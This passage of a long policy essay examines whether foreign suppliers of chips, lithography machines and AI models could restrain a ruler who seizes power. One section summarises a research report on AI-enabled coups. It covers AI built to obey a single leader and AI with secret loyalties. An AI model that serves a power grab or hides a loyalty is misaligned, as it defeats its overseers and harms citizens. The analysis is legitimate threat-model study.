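| Third factory | N2 and A16 | Machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| First packaging plant | Joining processors to memory | Early construction | No date announced |

TSMC had also started early work on a fourth factory by April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4.

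The first factory took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production, although the world's most experienced chipmaker was building it and every supplier was cooperating. The second will start volume production about two years after its building is finished, because workers must first install the machines and get them to produce usable chips consistently.

About 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond will be in Arizona when all the announced factories are running, but that will take a long time. In IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming estimated that the US would have under 15 percent of the company's most advanced production by 2029, though he said this before TSMC expanded its plans in July.

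Either share could be plenty for a ruler, because even a government that relies heavily on AI needs far fewer chips than the world's phone makers and cloud companies do, and a president could put the government's orders first. A bigger problem would be that Arizona cannot make a complete AI chip. In May 2026 its wafers were still being flown to Taiwan for testing and packaging, according to Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). Some of the factory's machines come from the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM and from Tokyo Electron, as TSMC noted when they arrived. TSMC hopes its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment will follow it to America, a Taiwanese minister said in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026), but this would require changes to regulations.

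### Engineers on loan

Many workers at the Phoenix factory also come from Taiwan. In May 2025 Axios reported that just over half of the 3,000 employees were American hires and the rest were Taiwanese, mostly on temporary assignments to train the newcomers. A year later more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). They made up nearly three in ten of the site's roughly 3,500 employees at the time.

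Americans are learning the work at TSMC in Arizona. One of the first hires, who joined in 2021, spent more than a year training in Taiwan, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). Another joined at 19 after a short technician course and expected to lead his team once his Taiwanese manager went home (Axios' *Meet the Arizonans working at TSMC* (2025)). But thirteen former employees sued TSMC, alleging that it favored Asian and Taiwanese workers.

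Replacing individual engineers is easier than replacing the company behind them. An economist in the Taipei Times (2024) cited research showing that what chipmakers learn is mostly specific to the firm, not to a particular generation of chips. TSMC is good at applying what it has learned from one process to the next, so a new plant abroad can succeed if it can draw on the Taiwanese parent's experience. The economist saw this as a reason for optimism about TSMC's Arizona plant, and the plant's profits since then support that view.

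If a president seized TSMC's Phoenix factories, the American staff could probably keep the N4 line running for some time, since they have been running it for two years. But the next processes would have to come from Taiwan, where 87 percent of TSMC's employees work, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. If TSMC stopped answering questions from Phoenix, the plant would gradually become outdated.

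A ruler who moves production home to avoid depending on foreigners also gives some leverage back to his own people. They can refuse to work, at least until machines can do their jobs too. The technicians in Phoenix are mostly citizens, so their position is more like that of Mitchell's coal miners than that of foreign suppliers.

### The raid in Georgia

Governments sometimes treat foreign specialists harshly even when they need them. On September 4, 2025, American immigration agents raided a construction site near Savannah, Georgia, where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a battery factory. They detained 475 people, including 317 South Koreans, and released video of workers in chains. Many of the Koreans worked for subcontractors that installed equipment.

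Immigration officials said the detainees had entered illegally, overstayed or broken the terms of their visas. Charles Kuck, a lawyer for several of the Koreans, said most were doing work their business visas allowed. He said no American company made the machines they were installing, and an American would need three to five years of training to do the job. President Trump seemed to accept the point about skills, since he delayed the workers' departure to ask whether they would stay and train Americans. One stayed, and the other 316 flew to Seoul on a plane their employers and government had arranged.

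South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned that companies would hesitate to invest in the United States if it could not give their specialists visas. LG suspended most business trips to the country and told staff already on such trips to come home or stay in their lodgings. Hyundai's chief executive expected the factory to open at least two to three months late. By the end of September the two governments had agreed that Koreans on short-term business visas could install, service and repair equipment, and the American embassy in Seoul was setting up a special desk for investors' visas.

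This is the closest recent example of foreign specialists leaving a project that a powerful government wanted. Their absence delayed the factory and helped win a concession within a month. But they left because of how the United States had treated them, which is a much stronger motive than sympathy for American voters would be. Their employers stayed, and two weeks after the raid Hyundai announced another $2.7 billion of investment in Georgia. A disputed election probably wouldn't make Hyundai reconsider its American plans if a raid that put hundreds of Koreans in chains did not.

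The raid also suggests that rulers may lose foreign specialists without intending to. One part of the US government emptied the site in a day after another part had spent years attracting the factory. A leader who takes power by promising to expel foreigners might find it hard to make exceptions for the ones he needs. TSMC has already had trouble getting visas for overseas staff in Arizona, even though the US government wants its factories more than almost any other foreign investment. Unlike the Gulf's migrant laborers, these specialists have good jobs to go back to, and few people can replace them.

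### Chinese substitutes

Countries have to copy what foreign suppliers won't sell them. China has tried hardest, and it has got furthest with chips made on DUV machines. SMIC uses these machines, with repeated exposures, to produce Huawei's AI processors in volume, despite low yields. In December 2025 TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip made with an improved version of SMIC's process, but the chip was still well behind the 5-nanometer chips that TSMC had been making since 2020.

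This achievement partly depended on foreign suppliers. TechInsights also found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, so Huawei was still using foreign components that it had stockpiled or obtained through intermediaries. ASML made most of the lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai startup, but that is still far from replacing hundreds of imported machines.

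The EUV project is more ambitious. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, by reverse-engineering the Dutch company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, and it had the most trouble with the precision optics that ASML gets from Zeiss.

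China's project would take nine to eleven years to produce a working chip, counting from 2019, when the Dutch government blocked the country's first purchase of an EUV machine. Producing chips at a reasonable cost would take longer. Few other governments could pay for such a project, and China also had a large chip industry, many trained engineers and a steady supply of nearly-as-good foreign machines to learn from. A dictator of a middle-sized country who lost his suppliers would have none of these advantages.

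Smuggling in an EUV machine may be a quicker way to get one. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that the US government believed such a machine could be operating in China. ASML denied this outright, saying it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). American officials offered no public evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information, so the accusation remains unproven.

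ASML's defense is relevant here whether or not the accusation is true. The company argued that nobody could move an EUV machine, let alone run it, without ASML knowing, because the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is about the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. ASML had an obvious interest in saying so, and its point about size is stronger than its point about servicing, because the Shenzhen team included people who used to work on these machines. They might be able to keep a stolen one running for a while, as long as nothing broke that only Zeiss or another Western supplier could replace.

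### How many engineers a ruler has to recruit

According to Reuters, China's recruiters offered the EUV engineers signing bonuses starting at 3 million yuan, or about $420,000, and help buying a home. Some recruits received identity cards in false names. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and had fewer professional ties to lose. Recruiters have also pursued people who are still employed. Bruyas (2026) reports in *Chip giant TSMC hikes salaries as Asia faces engineer drain* that Chinese rivals were offering several times the going salary, while TSMC gave its best performers raises of up to 9 percent.

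Recruitment is a serious weakness in the idea of worker refusal. Engineers who want to deny a ruler their skill need nearly everyone who has it to hold out, whereas the ruler needs only a few who won't. Suppose 500 people know how to do a certain job, and each has a 2 percent chance of accepting a very large bonus from a ruler whom the others have boycotted. If they decide independently, he can expect about ten recruits, and the chance that he gets none at all is

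0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 24,000. Widespread disgust with the ruler would lower the 2 percent, but it would have to fall to about 0.14 percent before he had an even chance of finding nobody.

However, if the research on TSMC is right that firms hold most of the knowledge, each of the ten engineers would bring only a piece of it. An expert on light sources may know little about mirrors, and no single expert can recreate ASML's network of thousands of suppliers. Consistent with this, the Shenzhen team had well-paid former insiders and a real machine to study but was still years from a working chip. Recruits would be much more useful to a ruler who already had the foreign machines and only needed someone to repair them.

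A home government can also make recruitment harder, as Washington did in 2022 when it barred Americans from working for China's advanced chip factories. American courts have punished the theft of trade secrets, and Gore-Langton mentions a 2018 ruling against a competitor founded by former ASML staff. But European governments can't easily stop a retired engineer from moving to Shenzhen, and ASML has few ways to check what former employees do there.

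### A workforce loyal to one person

A ruler would not have to recruit anybody if AI could do the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an Oxford research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Much like Sharp's theory, the report begins with the idea that soldiers, officials and workers restrain even a dictator because they might refuse to cooperate.

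AI systems could remove this restraint if they became better than the best human experts at the relevant work and if someone built them to obey a single leader. A general or president could then use them in place of soldiers. He would only have to automate part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. If the public went on strike, AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. Later he could replace even the people who had helped him take power, so he would no longer have to keep allies satisfied, as rulers normally do.

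The argument also covers manual work. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says that such robots would need much better technology, and that the AI it discusses is far more capable than what existed in April 2025.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect some resistance to such loyalty, because many people would want government and military AI to put the law above any one leader. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to demand obedience. In a war or an emergency, officials might accept AI systems without settling what the systems should do when the leader's orders are illegal.

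The argument works best for people inside the ruler's own institutions. He can order his tax office to install new software, but he can't decide staffing at ASML or TSMC. Only the managers of those companies can put AI and robots in their factories, and they would do so to save money or make better chips. If the managers did, their engineers would lose the power to refuse, because a walkout would no longer stop service work that had been automated. The company could still decline an order, and its home government could still forbid the sale.

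Automation abroad would therefore weaken the first view of foreign dependence, that workers and firms restrain a ruler, but it would not help the ruler much. Fewer people could stop the supply, and most of them would be executives and ministers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that appear to serve the institution that uses them but actually serve someone else. If a foreign chipmaker ran its factory on AI from a company in the ruler's country, and that AI were secretly loyal to him, he might gain influence in a plant where his police have no power. He might use it to keep deliveries going against the owner's wishes, or to copy the chipmaker's methods. This is speculative, but it would reverse the dependence, because the foreign supplier would rely on the ruler's AI.

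### Thinking work and hands-on work

A ruler who wanted to replace foreign suppliers with automation would need AI that can design chips, run the factory and maintain the machines. AI has progressed much further on some of these tasks than on others.

Automation is furthest along in chip design because all of the work happens on computers. Google has used AI since 2020 to arrange the parts of its own AI chips. In March 2026 the startup Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours without human help. The processor was far simpler than an AI accelerator, and the layout was for an imitation 7-nanometer process that universities use for research, so no factory could have made it as it stood. The result is still striking because the agent also did the work of the architects and the engineers who check designs. Most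 designers of AI chips are American, so automating design would reduce dependence on foreign workers more for a ruler in the Gulf than for one in Washington, and either would still need a factory to make the chips.

Chip factories automated much of their daily work long ago. Overhead carriers move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides which batch goes where. In early 2026 Samsung said it wanted AI to run its factories worldwide by 2030, with robots doing some of the handling and assembly. Most of the remaining jobs involve keeping the machines working and finding out why chips fail. TSMC still expects its first three Arizona factories to need 6,000 direct employees, or about 2,000 each.

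Maintenance is the hardest work to automate, and it also gives a supplier's engineers the most leverage. In December 2024, Lam Research introduced a robot called Dextro to service its etching machines. It cleans deposits from inside the machine, installs parts that wear out and tightens bolts more precisely than people usually do. But a technician has to move it between machines and operate it, and it handles only a short list of tasks on a few models. Lithography machines are much more complicated than etching machines, and their faults vary more.

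Different people can also do the thinking and the manual work in a repair. When ASML's specialists could not travel during the pandemic, they guided technicians at customers' factories through headsets that showed the specialists what the technicians saw. An AI system could replace the specialist well before a robot could replace the technician. If the technician is a local person with ordinary skills, subject to the ruler's police, the ruler could do without foreign experts much sooner than the state of robotics suggests.

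The ruler would still need service records and spare parts. ASML knows how its machines fail because it has serviced thousands of them and kept the records. Unless he stole those records, an AI system would have to learn by trial and error on machines that he cannot replace. Even a perfect diagnosis would be of little use if the repair required a new mirror from Zeiss.

### Which comes first

Automation might eventually supply the parts as well. AI could help design the mirrors, the lasers and the tools that make them, and robots could build the factories. A ruler who had all of that at home would no longer depend on foreign suppliers for hardware. Until then, he would need them more than ever, because the AI meant to replace them would run on chips they had made.

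The order of events therefore matters a great deal. Suppose foreign suppliers cut a ruler off on the day he seizes power. His stock of chips can meet his essential needs for S years, and he needs A years to complete an automated supply chain of his own. His shortage then lasts

A − S years, or no time at all if A is smaller than S

If a ruler needs only a fifth of his chips for policing, surveillance and taxes, S, the time he could maintain those functions after a cut-off, could be more than six years. They would be unaffected if he could automate the whole supply chain in five years, but if he needed ten, he would be short of chips for more than three years. The six-year estimate is probably too high, because the chips used to design mirrors and control robots can't also be used for surveillance.

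The ruler can improve his position by waiting. Each year that he stays within the law, he can keep buying chips, machines and advice from the suppliers he intends to do without, and A gets smaller. By the time he breaks the law, he may no longer need anything from them.

Elected leaders often can't wait that long. If a president has three years left in office and his country needs eight to automate its supply chain, he has to either leave on time or seize power while he still depends on foreigners. A ruling party or a hereditary monarch can wait longer. If AI speeds up the work, even a president might have enough time, although factories have so far taken years to build even with good plans.

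Suppliers can make themselves harder to replace without judging anyone's politics. ASML guards its drawings and service records to keep out competitors, and Zeiss guards its mirror-polishing methods for the same reason. This secrecy keeps every customer dependent for longer, including any who may later turn out to be planning a power grab. It works only if the companies' computer security can withstand AI systems that are now very good at breaking into networks.

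## Which governments are exposed and to whom

Suppliers' secrets protect them from every customer, but some customers could do far more than others to punish a refusal to supply. A dependent government's counter-leverage is what it can threaten in return. A government may badly need a foreign machine and still be fairly safe from being cut off, because the country that makes the machine needs its market, minerals or army.

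| Government | Needs from abroad | Who could withhold it | Counter-leverage | Would suppliers act over a power grab there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips, lithography, memory, chemicals, rare earths | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, China | Chip tools, design software, customers, military protection | Very unlikely alone, unlikely together |
| China | Service and parts for DUV machines, chemicals, design software | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | Rare earths, older chips, its market, penalties for foreign firms | Unlikely; they already withhold a lot |
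| Taiwan | Machines, chemicals, fuel, weapons | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | Most of the world's advanced chips | Diplomatic pressure, but hardly a cut-off |
| South Korea | Machines, chemicals, military protection | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | High-bandwidth memory | Some pressure, mainly American |
| Japan | Advanced chips, lithography, cloud services, military protection | Taiwan, the Netherlands, the United States | Photoresist and other materials | Some pressure, mainly American |
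| Netherlands | Optics, light sources, cloud services, advanced chips | Germany, the United States, Taiwan | EUV machines | Plausible, through the European Union |
| Gulf monarchies | Chips, models, foreign engineers | The United States | Energy, money, military bases | Unlikely |
| Small democracies that import AI | Chips, models, cloud services | The United States and its companies | Very little | More plausible than anywhere else |

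The last column is a judgment about the suppliers' governments, because a cut-off large enough to threaten a ruler would need at least their permission. The judgment is based mainly on how those governments have responded to past power grabs and what they would lose from a cut-off.

### The United States and its suppliers

Nearly every chip in an American government computer depends on foreigners at some stage. According to a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS 2025), chipmakers use ASML's machines to make roughly 90 percent of the world's chips. TSMC's plants in Arizona reduce the dependence on Taiwan but still need foreign machines, chemicals and packaging. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), argues that no amount of domestic investment could quickly replace what America's allies contribute.

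America's suppliers are at least as dependent on the United States. Customers in North America accounted for about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and it sells Taiwan most of the weapons that Taiwan hopes will deter China. A Taiwanese president who stopped chip exports to protest a power grab in Washington would risk Taiwan's survival for the sake of American voters. It is hard to imagine Taiwan's parliament or public accepting that.

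A cut-off would also affect the president last, because the federal government could take the chips it needed from companies such as Apple and Nvidia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, so an American ruler has a larger installed stock than any other.

China has recently had more success against the US government than any other foreign supplier. In October 2025 it announced a sweeping extension of its controls on rare earths. Three weeks later the two countries' presidents met, and China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Foreigners who control something the US government needs can therefore make it back down. But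 the Chinese government was defending its own trade, and it is among the governments least likely to risk anything for fair elections in America.

China may gain a second source of leverage over the United States through older chips. In an article for the Taipei Times, the economist Edoardo Campanella and the public-policy lecturer John Haigh cited an industry forecast that China would have almost 40 percent of the world's capacity for chips above 28 nanometers by 2032, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Cars, medical devices and fighter jets use such chips. Campanella and Haigh warned that a Chinese export ban could bring the American economy to a halt. That seems too strong, because buyers hold stocks and other countries also make these chips, but a shortage of cheap chips has stopped car factories before.

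### European calls to use ASML against Washington

Some Europeans want to use ASML in the same way. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, set out the general argument in *Brussels hold'em* (Gehrke, 2025), published in March 2025, when President Trump was threatening Europe with tariffs. He argued that American prosperity and power also depend on things Europeans control, which he called "mutual asymmetric dependency". He was responding to Trump's belief that the United States would come out ahead however far a trade dispute escalated. Gehrke listed dozens of measures and scored each from 1 to 10 for the damage it might do to Europe itself, without recommending any of them over the others. The Kyiv Post's *Europe Must Move Beyond ‘De-Risking’ to Build Credible Economic Deterrence* credits him with the point that limits on lithography exports would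 give Brussels significant leverage.

An article in IP Quarterly, a German foreign-policy magazine, went further and urged the EU to signal that it could restrict lithography exports to the United States by price or quantity, and to announce an end to its cooperation on export controls. It called this a "nuclear threat" but argued that Europe had no other way to regain leverage. The idea came up again in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. Analysts at Macquarie listed seven ways for Europe to retaliate, including an export tax on goods that Americans would struggle to replace, such as chipmaking equipment (Fortune, 2026). A tax would be easier to adjust than a ban and would hurt ASML less. Trump dropped the threat within days, before Europe had tried any of these measures.

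In *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (2026), the Belgian lecturer Wim Casteels made the best case against the idea. He pointed out that less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe and that an ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source for its machines. American law can apply to the technology abroad in a way that Dutch law cannot. Export control is also a national power in the EU, so in practice the Netherlands would have to act, and it has restricted ASML's sales to China only under American pressure. Casteels concluded that the American government is better placed than the Dutch government to pressure ASML.

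Casteels is probably right about who would suffer more, but the United States still could not replace the machines. The objection about national powers is also weaker than it looks, because the EU can retaliate as a bloc against economic pressure. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, allows export restrictions among other measures. Gehrke noted that using it takes long consultations and two votes, each by a qualified majority of member states. He proposed a fast track that might allow a decision within 72 hours.

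Europe has been reluctant to use such powers. In September 2025, the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* reported that the Anti-Coercion Instrument was still unused because Europe needs American military help. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also been ambivalent. In March 2025 he said that Europe must decide for itself what it wants and that nobody else should dictate to it (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). But he has also told the EU not to intervene directly in chip supply chains (Financial Times, *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*). A company that wants political support without political direction would be unwilling to take part in any campaign against an American ruler.

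Dutch and European officials have so far responded to American pressure mainly by lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American control over ASML's business in China. On November 26, 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passed, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters story relayed by China's state-run Global Times in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). Four days later, Sjoerdsma said that the large EU countries and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported him (*Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act*, Nieuws.nl, 2026). In early December, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (*Dutch Prime Minister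 Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, The Hague Insider, 2026).

There is no public sign that any of these officials plans to withhold machines from American chipmakers. The commentators who proposed it were concerned with tariffs, territory and export rules. None of them suggested doing it to defend American democracy, and it is unclear whether the Anti-Coercion Instrument would allow that. The law applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a decision on the EU or one of its members, and a president who cancelled an American election would not be doing that. Gehrke wanted to widen the law's definition to include "assaults on democratic processes", but he meant threats to Europe.

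### China and the threats that suppliers have already used

A threat works through the difference between two outcomes:

force of the threat = what the ruler gets if he behaves − what he gets if he doesn't

China cannot buy EUV machines whatever its leaders do, so suppliers cannot use the loss of those machines as a threat. Suppose unrestricted foreign chip technology would be worth 100 to a Chinese leader and existing controls already deny him 60. Suppliers can then threaten to take away at most the other 40, which would include repairs and parts for China's DUV machines. They could instead promise to return some of the 60 if he gave up a power grab. He would be right to doubt that promise, because Western governments imposed the controls out of fear of China's army, and that fear would remain.

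Each new restriction leaves suppliers with less to threaten. In 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing rules to two more of ASML's DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. In 2025 an ECFR study suggested controls on more DUV machines in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, if diplomacy failed (Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*). If Europe banned the machines over minerals, it could no longer threaten to ban them over a seizure of power in Beijing. The MATCH Act would have a similar effect, but Washington would be using up a threat that is now partly for the Dutch to make.

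ASML expects China to provide around 20 percent of its sales in 2026, as Quell reported, down from about a third in 2025. China would therefore lose fewer new machines if sales stopped, but it could also do less harm to ASML by refusing to buy them.

China has other ways to retaliate. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on rare earths and permanent magnets, which manufacturers need for electric vehicles, medical equipment, weapons and chipmaking tools. That June, the German Marshall Fund reported that the controls were hurting Europe more than companies and governments had publicly admitted. ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* describes China's position in minerals as a monopoly that gives it coercive power over key European industries. It argues that Europe has considerable leverage of its own but no strategy for using it.

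In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it. The Netherlands makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, but China could still put effective pressure on it by withholding chips that cost a few cents each and have nothing to do with advanced AI.

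China is also trying to deter foreign companies from obeying their own governments. A 2021 law already let Chinese organizations sue companies that carried out foreign sanctions against them. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had a contract to service machines at a factory in Shanghai and its home government forbade the work, ASML would break Dutch or American law if it sent an engineer and Chinese law if it didn't. The staff and property that the Chinese authorities could reach would mostly be in China, and would include Chinese engineers who had no part in the decision.

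The decrees target firms that follow foreign orders, so they might not cover a firm that stopped work out of conscience. But that firm would still have broken its contract, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to excuse it. Firms therefore have good reason to wait for an order from their own government, since a legal prohibition is at least a better excuse for breaking a contract than disapproval of Chinese politics.

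In China, the hardest problem for suppliers is recognizing a power grab. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so its leader can usually change a rule instead of breaking it, as Xi Jinping did with presidential term limits. A power grab in the strict sense would more likely be one faction arresting another. That happened in October 1976, a month after Mao's death, when his successor, Hua Guofeng, had four leading rivals seized without legal process. Western governments did not try to reverse the arrests, and many people in China and abroad welcomed them.

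### Power grabs in the supplier countries

Power grabs could also happen in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Each depends on the other three and on the United States, but much of what they buy from one another goes into products they export. If Zeiss stopped sending mirrors to ASML, the Dutch economy would suffer and chipmakers everywhere would run short of machines, but a Dutch ruler could still run the police. To weaken his hold on the state directly, foreigners would have to cut off the finished chips and cloud services that his government offices use.

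Two of these governments have put this kind of pressure on another country, though neither did so to defend a constitution. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. It cited national security, but the move followed South Korean court rulings that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans for forced labor during the colonial period. Hydrogen fluoride shipments nearly stopped for a time. The factories kept running on stocks and substitutes, and the South Korean government funded research into domestic supplies. It also threatened to leave an intelligence-sharing agreement that the United States valued, which drew the United States into the dispute. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after the two governments had reconciled over the rulings.

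Taiwan's attempt was shorter. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there and told it to move out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits within days because South Africa had asked for talks. Small suppliers are evidently willing to use chips as leverage in disputes over their own diplomatic standing, at least against a country that can do little to retaliate.

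If someone seized power in Taipei, Seoul or Tokyo, the most important foreign government would be the United States. Its record in South Korea is discouraging. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979 and extended martial law the following May, and his troops killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. The United States had great influence over South Korea because it was defending the country against North Korea. It left Chun in power, but used some of that influence to save the life of Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader whom Chun's courts had sentenced to death. In return, Chun received an early invitation to Ronald Reagan's White House.

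The United States responded a little more firmly to President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in 2024. It postponed joint talks on nuclear planning, but by then Koreans had already defeated him. A longer crisis would have been harder for the United States, because any real pressure on South Korea's military might have encouraged North Korea.

Taiwan would be the most difficult case. The United States protected and armed its government through 38 years of martial law that ended in 1987, and since then Taiwan has become far more important to the American economy. A ruler who seized power in Taipei would control most of the world's advanced chip production. Foreign governments could block servicing of TSMC's machines, but that would cut off their own supply of chips. China might also see an opportunity in the confusion, which would give every friendly government a reason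 to settle quickly with whoever commanded Taiwan's army.

A Japanese ruler would have some of the same protection. He could answer a cut-off by withholding photoresist, which would stop chip factories abroad. But Japan relies heavily on American cloud companies and on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. The United States could therefore put serious pressure on him if it was willing to risk its bases in Japan.

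The Netherlands belongs to the EU, the only organization on this list with formal penalties for members that abandon the rule of law. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights and withhold its funds, and it has frozen billions of euros intended for Hungary. Withholding funds would be a weaker threat against the Dutch, who pay more into the EU budget than they receive. But the Dutch economy depends on open borders with Germany and Belgium, and ASML depends on German optics, which gives the German government separate leverage over the company. The Netherlands' neighbors could act against the Dutch government without fearing for their own defense, unlike Taiwan or South Korea in a dispute with the United States.

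### Nineteen days without Anthropic's models

Most governments don't make AI hardware or train any of the leading models. They buy chips, rent cloud computing or pay for access to models that run in someone else's data center. A foreign government can cut off access to those models almost at once, as the United States did in June 2026.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reconstructs the episode. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required the company to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working legally in the United States, even those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 a second letter exempted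 some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, the more specialized model. Fable came back for international users on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

The interruption lasted 19 days. The order was meant to restrict users outside the United States, and Casteels describes the interruption that way, but Anthropic's American users also lost access. Reports attributed the order to the discovery of a way around the safeguards that would have let people use the models to find software flaws and write attacks. It was not meant to punish a foreign ruler. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

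A ruler who had put an American model in his tax office or his intelligence service would lose it the same day, just as he would lose rented computing. But models are easier to replace than chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. British and American government testers found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A model that far behind would probably still be good enough to search phone records or process tax returns. China could restrict its companies' future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but it could not take back copies already downloaded.

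Foreign suppliers could most plausibly act against a power grab in a small country with an elected government. If the president of a country of five million people shut down parliament, an American cloud company would lose little by dropping his ministries as customers, and he could hardly retaliate. Serrano's government in Guatemala was in a comparable position when it fell in 1993, though it stood to lose trade preferences rather than computing power. But a broad order would also hit hospitals, newspapers and the president's opponents, as the Anthropic order hit American businesses, so a supplier would do better to close particular government accounts.

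Local courts can give importers some protection. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A ruler with obedient judges could use his courts in the same way, though a company with no staff or property in his country could ignore them.

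### The Gulf monarchies

The Gulf monarchies import far more AI and have more to bargain with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize it. American companies own much of the equipment and update the models. If their staff left, the systems would gradually fall behind, but the chips would still be in the country and the ruler could seize them.

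The United States has attached conditions to this trade, mostly about China. The Emirati AI company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These cases suggest that a Gulf government will change its behavior to get American chips when Washington asks for something specific that does not endanger the ruling family. None of the conditions concerned how the two countries choose their rulers.

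A power grab in the Gulf would probably take place inside the ruling family. In 1995 the crown prince of Qatar deposed his father, who was in Switzerland, and the United States quickly recognized the son. Today Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Gulf investment funds are also paying for data centers abroad, including a joint venture of more than $30 billion in France. Foreign governments would have a lot to lose by objecting to a new emir, and there would be no election result for them to defend.

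The Gulf's greater exposure may be to its neighbors. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Gulf monarchies depend on the United States to protect the data centers and supply their chips, which makes them very sensitive to American wishes. But this dependence also makes them partners in an American war, and Washington is less likely to punish a partner over its domestic politics.

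### Whether suppliers could act together

If America's suppliers acted together, no competitor could replace what any one of them withheld, and the US government would have to spread its retaliation among them.

Suppose four supplier governments each think that restoring lawful government in Washington is worth $20 billion a year to them. The president can do $60 billion of harm in total before the damage to his own country makes him stop. If all four act, he gives in, but each first suffers $15 billion of harm and so gains 20 − 15 = $5 billion. A government that acts alone suffers all $60 billion and achieves nothing. If p is the chance that the other three will join, and they either all join or all stay out, acting pays only when

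5p − 60(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60/65 ≈ 0.92

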